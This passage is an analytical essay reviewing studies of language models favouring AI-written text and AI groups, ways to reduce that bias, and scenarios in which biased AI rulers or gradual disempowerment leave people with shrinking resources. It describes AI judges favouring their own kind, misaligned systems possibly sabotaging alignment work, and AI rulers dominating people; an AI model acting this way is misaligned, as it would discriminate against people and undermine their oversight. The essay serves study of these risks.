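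The added line also affected practical advice. When GPT-4o was told it was ChatGPT, it rated a hospital chatbot's safety at 4.77 out of 7 if GPT powered the product and 4.61 if Gemini did. When it was told it was Gemini, the ratings were 4.57 and 5.12. Across three such tasks, ratings favoured the option linked to the assigned identity 65.6% of the time. Telling the models to be neutral and unbiased lowered this only to 64.9%.

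Lehr and colleagues argue that the models weren't role-playing because that instruction failed, but a model can play ChatGPT and still give what it expects ChatGPT's unbiased opinion to be. Better evidence against role-playing is that both models associated "me" with good words even when nobody had assigned them an identity. People make the same association, so the models could have learned it from human text. Both origins would then contribute, since human text would link "me" to "good" and the instructions would determine who "me" refers to.

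All of these choices were between AI companies and their products. GPT-4o gave the bad words to Claude and Gemini, which are also AI systems, so it favoured one identity and not AI as a class. To test the wider category, researchers could tell the same model that it is an AI assistant, that it is a human, or nothing about itself, and then have it divide points between a person and an AI system. If the self-description matters, the model should favour whichever side it was told it belongs to. Soffer and colleagues came close by telling models they were AI assistants, but never told them they were human. Wang and colleagues' agents were playing school pupils.

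Soffer and colleagues found one result that counts against simple deference to people. When one human gave the correct answer and the AI assistants gave a wrong one, models followed the AI majority more often than when no human spoke, although a correct answer from one participant should have made the majority easier to resist. The same thing happened when the groups were colours or model families, and the increase was smallest when the correct outsider was human. The boundary between groups seems to have mattered more than which groups they were. The effect disappeared when models reasoned step by step.

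Developers say little in public about how they want models to weigh such peers. According to Soffer and colleagues, OpenAI's Model Spec (December 2025) and Anthropic's constitution for Claude (January 2026) deal mainly with whose instructions a model should follow, and tell it to treat the output of tools and subordinate agents as information. The documents don't settle how much weight another agent's answer deserves when it conflicts with the model's own. A model could obey these rules and still trust AI systems more readily than people.

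Without knowing more about the training, we can't tell whether it caused the favour toward AI peers, failed to remove it or never addressed it. Soffer and colleagues suspect that training agents in teams could strengthen this favour, because developers reward the agents for cooperating. They also cite Asvin G. and Jack Lindsey's finding that assistant training teaches models to distinguish their own text from other models' text, which base models (those without this training) don't do. This ability gives a model a sense of "self" in the narrow way Lehr and colleagues measured, but it separates the model from other AI systems instead of grouping it with them.

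### Rewriting texts and hiding authorship

If judges respond to style, rewriting both texts in one style should reduce the bias. Li and colleagues had a Qwen model remove the students' distinctive style, layout or wording while keeping the content. For the students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the leakage score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when style was removed, 9.8% when layout was removed and 11.2% when wording was removed. For the students of Llama and Gemini, it fell less, from 18.8% to 14.6%, 14.5% and 18.2% respectively. *Beyond the Surface* reduced self-preference by a third to a half, which is similar to the reductions for the first pair but larger than those for the second.

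Results were worse when Li and colleagues checked GPT-4's verdicts against human ones. They measured how often GPT-4 wrongly favoured models trained on GPT output, minus how often it wrongly favoured the competitor. This error was 17.8 points at first and 18.7 after paraphrasing. Telling the judge about the bias didn't help (18.3), and reasoning helped only a little (15.6). The best method reduced the error to 7.3 by estimating the judge's bias from a separate set of examples and correcting its verdicts to match. This doesn't change the model itself, so it wouldn't help with an agent whose choices nobody corrects.

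Rewriting has another drawback when a human wrote one of the texts. If a model puts both into assistant style, the comparison becomes fairer to the human author's ideas, but the judge no longer sees the author's own wording. That may be acceptable for a safety manual, but wording is much of what the judge is supposed to assess in a short story or a personal statement.

Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried to stop judges from recognising their own answers. Replacing a few words with synonyms reliably reduced self-preference, but it returned when they removed more of the stylistic differences. They conclude that models can recognise and favour their own work at several levels of meaning. A simpler possible explanation is that once two answers share a style, they differ mainly in what they say, and a judge tends to agree with its own conclusions.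 Roytburg and colleagues found that judges often accept another model's wrong answer for the same reason, and rewording would not prevent this.

### Changing the model

Researchers can also intervene inside the model. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) recorded a judge model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, during biased and unbiased verdicts. The researchers used the average difference between the two as a steering vector, adding it to the activations in one layer while the model judged news summaries. This brought the model's preferences close to the unbiased average, whether or not it was told each summary's source. But the vector captures whatever distinguishes the two sets of verdicts, so it could also suppress a justified preference for a better summary.

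A more drastic intervention had severe side effects. *Localized, unstable, and entangled* (Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) searched four older models for the internal connections behind the "we" and "they" bias, then replaced the signals along the 1% that seemed most important. In Llama 3 8B, this reduced the bias score by 35.6%, compared with 9.9% for an equal number of random connections. In the smallest GPT-2, the reductions were 3.2% and 1.6%. The models also became substantially worse at judging grammar, completing everyday scenarios and predicting text.

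Prama and colleagues conclude that the bias is entangled with general language ability, but this may be partly due to their measure. They located the connections by measuring how positive the model's next word was likely to be. By that measure, all four models were slightly more positive after "they" prompts than after "we" prompts, and the expected favour toward "we" appeared only in longer continuations. They may therefore have found connections that handle positive and negative words in general, which a model could hardly lose without damage.

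Retraining looks more practical. In a 2025 study, Prama and colleagues had models write balanced judgements to replace biased ones, then trained the models to prefer the balanced versions. This reduced the difference in sentiment by up to 69%. After the same kind of training, none of the 300 connections in Llama 3 that had mattered most for favouring "we" were still in the top 300. The training may have removed the old mechanism or merely rerouted it. Training on Shakespeare, which had nothing to do with bias, also replaced half of the top 300, so a change in the connections is poor evidence that the mechanism is gone.

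### What would remain

Suppose a judge model adds 8 points to any text in assistant style and another 3 when it identifies the author as an AI. In a blind test where it can't identify the author, AI text has an 8-point advantage. Rewriting all the texts in one style removes this advantage, so the evaluator may report that the pro-AI bias is gone. But the other 3 points will appear once the texts are labelled by source. If those points reflect loyalty to AI systems, that loyalty could also affect how the model divides money between a person and an AI agent, where there is no text to rewrite.

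The second number would be negative for most of the judges in the labelling experiments, so removing only their preference for AI style would leave them biased against text labelled as AI-written.

Removing the preference for AI-written text could also help to identify its cause. Researchers could remove it with a steering vector, then repeat the experiments on dividing points and following majorities. If the model's treatment of AI systems also changed, the two behaviours would probably share a mechanism. Before drawing that conclusion, researchers would need to check that the vector hadn't simply made the model worse at the tasks, for instance by testing whether it still divided points sensibly between two people.

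## From biased judgement to the treatment of people under AI rule

If AI systems one day decide who gets jobs, money, energy and legal protection, a bias that now affects the choice between two product descriptions could affect how people live. The argument that it would lead such systems to treat people badly has five premises:

1. Language models favour AI.
2. The favour follows group membership, so it extends to AI systems themselves and not only to their prose.
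3. It would survive in more capable systems.
4. In a system with power, it would outweigh the system's other values.
5. Favouring AI systems would mean treating people badly.

The argument needs all five premises to be true. If each had an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only 33%. That figure is probably too low, because the premises partly support one another. For example, a model with real group loyalty would also be more likely to keep it. But a person can find every premise plausible and still reasonably doubt the conclusion.

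### Favour toward AI as a group

The first premise has the most support when models aren't told who wrote each text. The product experiment and Xu and colleagues' résumé study both support it. But many models score a text lower when it is labelled as AI-written, and recent models preferred human summaries to AI ones. The claim that models favour AI is therefore too broad, and the evidence supports only the narrower claim that they favour unlabelled AI-written text in some tasks. That preference may still matter commercially, since sellers and applicants seldom disclose that a chatbot wrote their text.

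But a preference for AI-written prose would not give an AI ruler a reason to allocate more electricity to a data centre than to a town. The argument needs its second premise to supply that reason. The best evidence for this premise is the conformity experiment, in which models followed a wrong majority more often when it was labelled as AI assistants. GPT-4o also appeared to rank other AI systems' wellbeing above that of certain people, though this is weaker evidence. Most of the label experiments count against the premise, as does the finding that models protected a human colleague about as often as an AI one.

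A human seller loses the sale whether the buyer's agent is loyal to AI or just likes a certain style, so a defender could say that the motive is irrelevant. But this defence abandons the premise of group loyalty, and the motive matters because people can satisfy a taste for AI prose by using a chatbot but cannot become AI systems. A defender could also say that group loyalty is weak in today's assistants but will grow as developers train agents to work in teams. Soffer and colleagues suspect this, but it is still a conjecture, and the second premise remains the weakest of the first three.

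### Whether the favour would last

Greater capability should remove some kinds of favouritism towards AI but not others. A model that wrongly believes AI solutions are better, or that rates a product more highly because its description reads smoothly, is making a mistake, and more capable systems make fewer mistakes. A taste in Becker's sense doesn't depend on a mistake. A system could know exactly what people would lose if it chose the AI system and still prefer to do so, so intelligence alone wouldn't remove the taste. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models choose more consistently, which gives this some support because it suggests that preferences become more settled as models grow.

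The newest results, however, mostly show less group bias. The latest OpenAI and Anthropic models in Chen's experiment divided points evenly between groups when giving was free, and the AI label no longer had a significant effect on conformity when models reasoned step by step. Assistant training also reduced the group biases that Hu and colleagues measured.

Tom Davidson's rough notes on AI risk, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, give a further reason to doubt that a mild bias would last. Developers will set millions of AI systems to work on alignment, the problem of making AI serve human interests. If those systems are reasonably well aligned, Davidson expects them to keep improving their successors. If they are badly misaligned, they may sabotage the work, which would be a much more serious problem than a mild bias. Davidson allows that an intermediate degree of misalignment might persist.

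A preference that models share may well persist, because developers use models to check other models, and a checker with the same preference won't flag it. An even split of points between groups in Tajfel's task isn't very reassuring either, because a capable model could recognise the task and know which answer looks fair.

### Whether it would outweigh other values

In *With Malice Toward None and Charity for Some*, Greenwald and Pettigrew (2014) describe how a weak preference can decide something important. A manager has to grade two employees, Sylvia and Robert, whose equally good work falls between "meets expectations" and "exceeds expectations". The manager's daughter goes to school with Sylvia's, and the manager knows that Sylvia missed work because her child was ill. Sylvia gets the higher grade, then a promotion. Robert, who also missed work for reasons the manager never learned,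 gets the lower grade. The manager may value fairness a great deal, but fairness didn't determine which grade to give, so the personal connection did.

An AI government would face many such cases. But the fourth premise requires a preference strong enough to outweigh other values, not just to settle close calls. Suppose an AI ruler gives an AI system's interests a weight of 1.1 and a person's a weight of 1. It would still side with the person whenever the person had more than 10% more at stake, so it wouldn't cut power to a hospital to make a chatbot slightly faster. It would do that only if the bias were many times larger or its concern for people were very weak.

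The better defence of the fourth premise is that once an AI holds power, nobody outside it can correct its decisions. A customer can overrule a shopping agent, and a court can overrule an employer. If nobody can overrule an AI ruler, a bias that never decides an important case can still decide thousands of small ones, and people have no way to recover what they lose.

### Whether favouring AI means harming people

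Brewer's distinction between attachment and hostility matters most for the fifth premise. Greenwald and Pettigrew use a 1971 experiment to illustrate how attachment alone can do harm. Researchers rang homes in Brooklyn, pretending to be stranded drivers who had dialled a wrong number with their last coin, and asked whoever answered to call a mechanic. White people helped 65% of the callers who sounded white and 53% of those who sounded black. Three repetitions gave similar results. People could decline without disliking the caller, but a driver who was really stranded would still have gone without their help. Greenwald and Pettigrew argue that favouritism now causes more discrimination in the United States than hostility does, though they acknowledge that few studies have tested the link directly.

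People avoid harming outsiders when they have another way to help their own side. *“Ingroup love” and “outgroup hate” in intergroup conflict between natural groups* (Weisel and Böhm, 2015) describes a game in which players can give up money to benefit their group. When the only way to help the group also took money from a rival group, contributions were about 30%. When earlier researchers added an option that helped the group without affecting the rivals, contributions to the harmful option fell to about 6%. Weisel and Böhm ran the game with German football fans and political party supporters, who had real rivals, and found that these players were also mostly reluctant to do harm. Stronger rivalry made them less willing to help the other side, but no more willing to hurt it.

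The exception was groups divided by moral convictions. Brewer similarly warns that a group convinced of its moral superiority can use that belief to justify dominating others. An AI system could reason this way without disliking people. It might conclude that they are too selfish or incompetent to govern themselves. Davidson, who thinks handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be very good, describes human decision-makers in much the same way.

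So the fifth premise is true when AI systems and people compete for something scarce, such as land or energy, and nothing limits what people can lose, but it is false as a general rule.

### Four outcomes for people

A biased AI ruler could leave people in very different positions. Comparing each outcome with what people could expect from an indifferent AI shows how much the bias matters. An indifferent AI pursues some goal of its own and gives no weight to the wellbeing of people or of other AI systems. It keeps people around if they are useful, removes them if they are in the way, and otherwise ignores them.

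| Outcome | How the biased AI treats people | Compared with an indifferent AI |
|---|---|---|
| Equal standing | Other values or firm rules keep the bias out of decisions that affect people | Better |
| Protected but lower standing | Guarantees their safety and basic needs, but gives AI systems most of the rest and most of the say | Safer, though possibly less free |
| Gradual loss of resources | Favours AI systems a little in each decision, with no minimum for people | Better or worse, depending on whether people have anything to trade |
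| Deliberate harm | Gives up something to make people worse off | Worse |

Deliberate harm requires hostility, but an indifferent AI could also kill people, for example by covering farmland with solar panels. It would have no reason to pursue survivors who were out of its way.

Unlike an indifferent AI, a biased AI that still values people will help them when doing so takes few resources. How far this protects them depends on whether extra resources become less useful as a group gets more. Suppose an AI ruler divides 100 units of energy, giving AI systems' interests a weight of 1 and people's a weight of 0.2. If each group's benefit rises with the logarithm of its share, so that each extra unit helps less than the last, the ruler does best by its own standards by dividing the energy in proportion to the weights. People then get 0.2/1.2 of it, or about 17 units.

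If every unit is as useful as the last, the best division gives AI systems all 100 units, even if the ruler values people 99% as much as AI systems. If people's needs level off but AI systems can always use more computing power, people get a fixed amount and AI systems get everything the economy adds later, which is the clearest case of protected but lower standing. An AI indifferent to people would give them nothing for their own sake in any of these cases.

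People might still prefer the indifferent AI. If it needed something built, it would buy from whoever offered the best terms, while a biased AI might turn down a better human offer. It might also want fewer resources. An AI that cares only about running a railway needs a limited amount of land, but one that cares about AI systems in general can find a use for nearly all of it. If people tried to shut down some AI systems, a biased AI might turn hostile, but an indifferent one wouldn't take offence on their behalf. A biased AI that valued people could also keep them comfortable while making all their decisions for them.

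### How a small bias compounds

Gradual loss can begin with a bias too small for anyone to notice. Suppose people and AI systems each start with half of all resources. In every round, the allocators divide everything again in proportion to what each side already has, but they give AI recipients a weight of 1.1 and human recipients a weight of 1. After *n* rounds,

human share = 1 / (1 + 1.1^*n*).

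| Round | Human share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% |
| 1 | 47.6% |
| 5 | 38.3% |
| 10 | 27.8% |
| 20 | 12.9% |
| 40 | 2.2% |

People's share falls by only 2.4 percentage points in the first round. The further decline depends on the assumption that each round starts from the result of the last, as when investors put more money into firms that are already large. If the allocators instead divided a fresh pot every round and ignored earlier results, people's share would fall to 47.6% in the first round and stay there.

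The example also assumes that biased systems decide the whole allocation in each round. If they decided only a fifth of it, and the rest followed existing shares, people would still have about 41% after 20 rounds.

Another assumption is that the bias never changes. Simulations of promotion in companies show how important this assumption is. *Simulating Gender Stratification* (Robison-Cox, Martell and Emrich, 2007) compared possible reasons why so few women reach the top of companies, and found that giving men a bonus in their evaluations had the strongest effect. But when *Modeling Gender Differences in the Job Promotion Process* (Meldgin, Mitchell and Oswald, 2024) repeated an influential earlier simulation, men's advantage took decades of ordinary promotion cycles to build up, and it depended on a constant gap between men's and women's average ratings. AI systems could get through 20 rounds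 much faster than a company does, because they could reallocate money every day. However, developers replace models every few months, and the next model may lean less toward AI, or lean in the opposite direction.

Redistribution can stop the decline even if the bias remains. If a tax moves 2% of the AI side's resources to people after each round, the human share settles at 22% instead of falling toward zero. A tax of about 4.5% keeps it at half. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that considers letting AI systems run corporations, suggests that such taxes might do less economic damage than taxes on people, because an AI system may not have leisure to choose over work when work pays less. It also points out that people would keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. Both remedies depend on the biased systems not controlling the tax office or the legislature.

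A falling share doesn't always make people poorer. If total resources grew by 7% a round, people would have about as much after 20 rounds as they started with, despite owning only 13% of the total. After that they would get poorer, because once the human share is small, it shrinks by about an eleventh each round, and offsetting that would take growth of about 10% a round.

### The gate tax and cumulative disadvantage

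Laurito and colleagues forecast two ways in which the preference for AI-written text could hurt people. In the more conservative one, AI systems remain assistants, and businesses and institutions use them to sort through many offers, applications and proposals. Anyone who wants to pass this screening then has to pay for writing help from a leading model, a cost Laurito and colleagues call a "gate tax". It shuts out people who can't or won't pay and is unfair to those who do, because they are paying to avoid discrimination. If models rate human prose lower when it shows signs of the writer's class or ethnicity, the people they mark down most may be those least able to afford the writing help.

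The tax may be small in money terms. A product description costs very little to generate, and if models favour the same kind of writing, almost any leading model will do. But the models in the experiment favoured GPT-4's product descriptions much more than GPT-3.5's, so people may have to keep paying for newer models to keep up. Once everybody pays, nobody gains an advantage, and people who would rather write in their own voice have given that up as well as the money.

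In the other forecast, which Laurito and colleagues call speculative, AI agents trade for themselves, and only they and the companies that own the best models can use those models. People couldn't avoid the bias by paying for access, and the agents might gradually come to deal mostly with one another. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, predicts that people will probably compete first with teams of humans and AI assistants, and only later with autonomous agents.

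Repeated losses can reinforce one another, which sociologists and economists call cumulative disadvantage. People who lose sales have less capital to invest, and AI agents that prefer one another form networks that are hard for people to enter. With less money and fewer contacts, people may eventually make worse offers, and then even an unbiased buyer will have good reason to expect less of them. The kind of preference Becker described will then have turned into the accurate discrimination Phelps described.

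Becker's theory also implies that perfect competition should reduce discrimination over time, because a firm that passes over better offers earns less than its rivals. Laurito and colleagues reply that discrimination can last in later economic models, which account for the difficulty of finding partners and for people's limited reasoning. With AI, there is a further problem. Competition works against a bias only if some competitors lack it, and the same bias appeared in language models from several companies. The bias must also be expensive. If an agent uses prose to choose between two equally good products, its owner loses no money, so competition would never correct the bias, even though the human seller would lose every time.

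### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their future even to unbiased AI. (Kulveit also worked on the product experiment.) In its account, economies and governments serve people now partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions depend on people. In the United States, pay for labour makes up about 60% of national output, and consumer spending about 70%. Firms need workers and customers, while governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, some of whom may refuse an order. If AI systems take over these roles, institutions lose much of their reason to look after people.

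No AI system has to seek power for this to happen. Firms hand decisions to AI because their competitors do, and states do the same because their rivals do. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two results. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but have less and less influence over what the economy produces. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some can't afford necessities. Relative disempowerment resembles protected but lower standing, and absolute disempowerment is the end point of gradual loss.

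Bias would speed this process up, though it isn't part of the argument. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms to let AI systems decide whom to hire, where to invest and which suppliers to use, and a preference for AI could affect all these decisions. They also expect AI systems to influence culture by selecting what people read and watch, which may favour material that AI systems can easily process and pass on. Language models' shared preference for AI-written text looks like an early, mild example of this.

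They warn that remedies can move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people depend on a state that no longer needs revenue from their work. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares this with states that get most of their revenue from oil, and argues for taxing AI now, before governments lose the incentive. It overstates the comparison by claiming that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Both governments spend heavily on their citizens but give them little say, so they are a better example of people with protected but lower standing than of people who are ruined.

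In *Gradual Empowerment?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), the economist Tyler Cowen objects that the paper gives no real argument that AI systems would collude against people. He points out that any individual would be helpless against a society united against them, yet this hardly ever happens to anyone but extreme criminals, because people don't collude that well. Chinese and American AI systems seem unlikely to collude that well either. Cowen expects widespread ownership of AI and lasting checks and balances.

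In Kulveit and colleagues' account, each firm and state acts for its own advantage, so their argument doesn't rely on collusion. A shared bias would weaken Cowen's objection further. A seller whom one agent treats unfairly can normally go to another, but that doesn't help if every agent has the same preference. Checks and balances would therefore require AI systems with different preferences as well as different owners.

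Davidson objects that if AI does all the work, the income goes to whoever owns the AI, and the owners are people. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition might push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, and governments could tax whatever was left. Davidson therefore expects power to become concentrated in a few people. He thinks extreme concentration of power and a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI are each about ten times as likely as a future in which everybody loses power even though developers have solved the technical problem of alignment.

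This is a good reason to doubt that the people who own and control AI would lose out, but it gives little reassurance to everyone else. It also depends on AI systems investing and spending faithfully on their owners' behalf. Davidson says one way the human share could fall is if imperfectly aligned AI makes these decisions. A bias toward AI-run companies would be a small failure of that kind, but it would be repeated in every portfolio the AI systems manage.

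Jedlička (2026) in *Why do we need social singularity?* criticises scenarios of this type for including only feedback that makes matters worse. People notice what is happening to them and organise. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers did the same to threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike, partly for rules on the use of AI. Jedlička also expects regions to diverge, with European welfare states perhaps better able to absorb job losses than the United States.

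Resistance makes a smooth, worldwide decline less likely, but it may not succeed. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI-run surveillance and policing could stop protests before they had any effect. Timing probably matters a great deal, because a strike works only while employers still need the strikers.

### If AI systems have moral status

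Some AI systems may have, or come to have, interests that matter morally, for instance because they can suffer. A ruler that ignored those interests would be biased against AI. Fairness would require giving comparable interests the same weight, whoever has them. Giving AI interests 1.1 times the weight of comparable human interests would therefore be too much, but giving them no weight would be a much larger error.

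This objection can't justify a preference for AI-written text, because a chatbot gains nothing when its text is chosen. The objection applies to experiments in which an AI system would receive the benefit, such as those that compare a year of wellbeing for a model with a year for a person. Even there, it supports counting AI systems' interests, but not putting them ahead of people's.

Even a fair ruler might leave people with a small share, which complicates the compounding example. Developers can copy an AI system for little more than the cost of the hardware. If each copy's interests counted for a thousandth of a person's, a billion copies would count for as much as a million people, and at equal weight they would count for as much as a billion. Philosophers may disagree about whether identical copies should count separately, but if copies should, a falling human share wouldn't prove bias.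 An investigator would have to check how much weight the ruler gave to comparable interests of people and AI systems.

Whoever decides whether AI systems have rights is likely to have a stake in the answer. An AI ruler would be judging claims made by its own side. People have obvious reasons to deny that their software has rights, but they can also have reasons to exaggerate its claims. Davidson imagines a society that supports AI rights partly as an excuse to hand resources to AI systems for profit, even when the systems use them for nothing that anyone values. A sincere but false belief in AI suffering could harm people as much as favouritism would.

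How an AI ruler treats animals could reveal favouritism towards AI systems. If it accepts certain behaviour as evidence of suffering in AI systems, it should accept equally good evidence in pigs, and give pigs resources on the same terms. If it demanded much stronger evidence for pigs and people than for AI systems, it would be favouring its own group, even if it was sincere in what it said about moral status.
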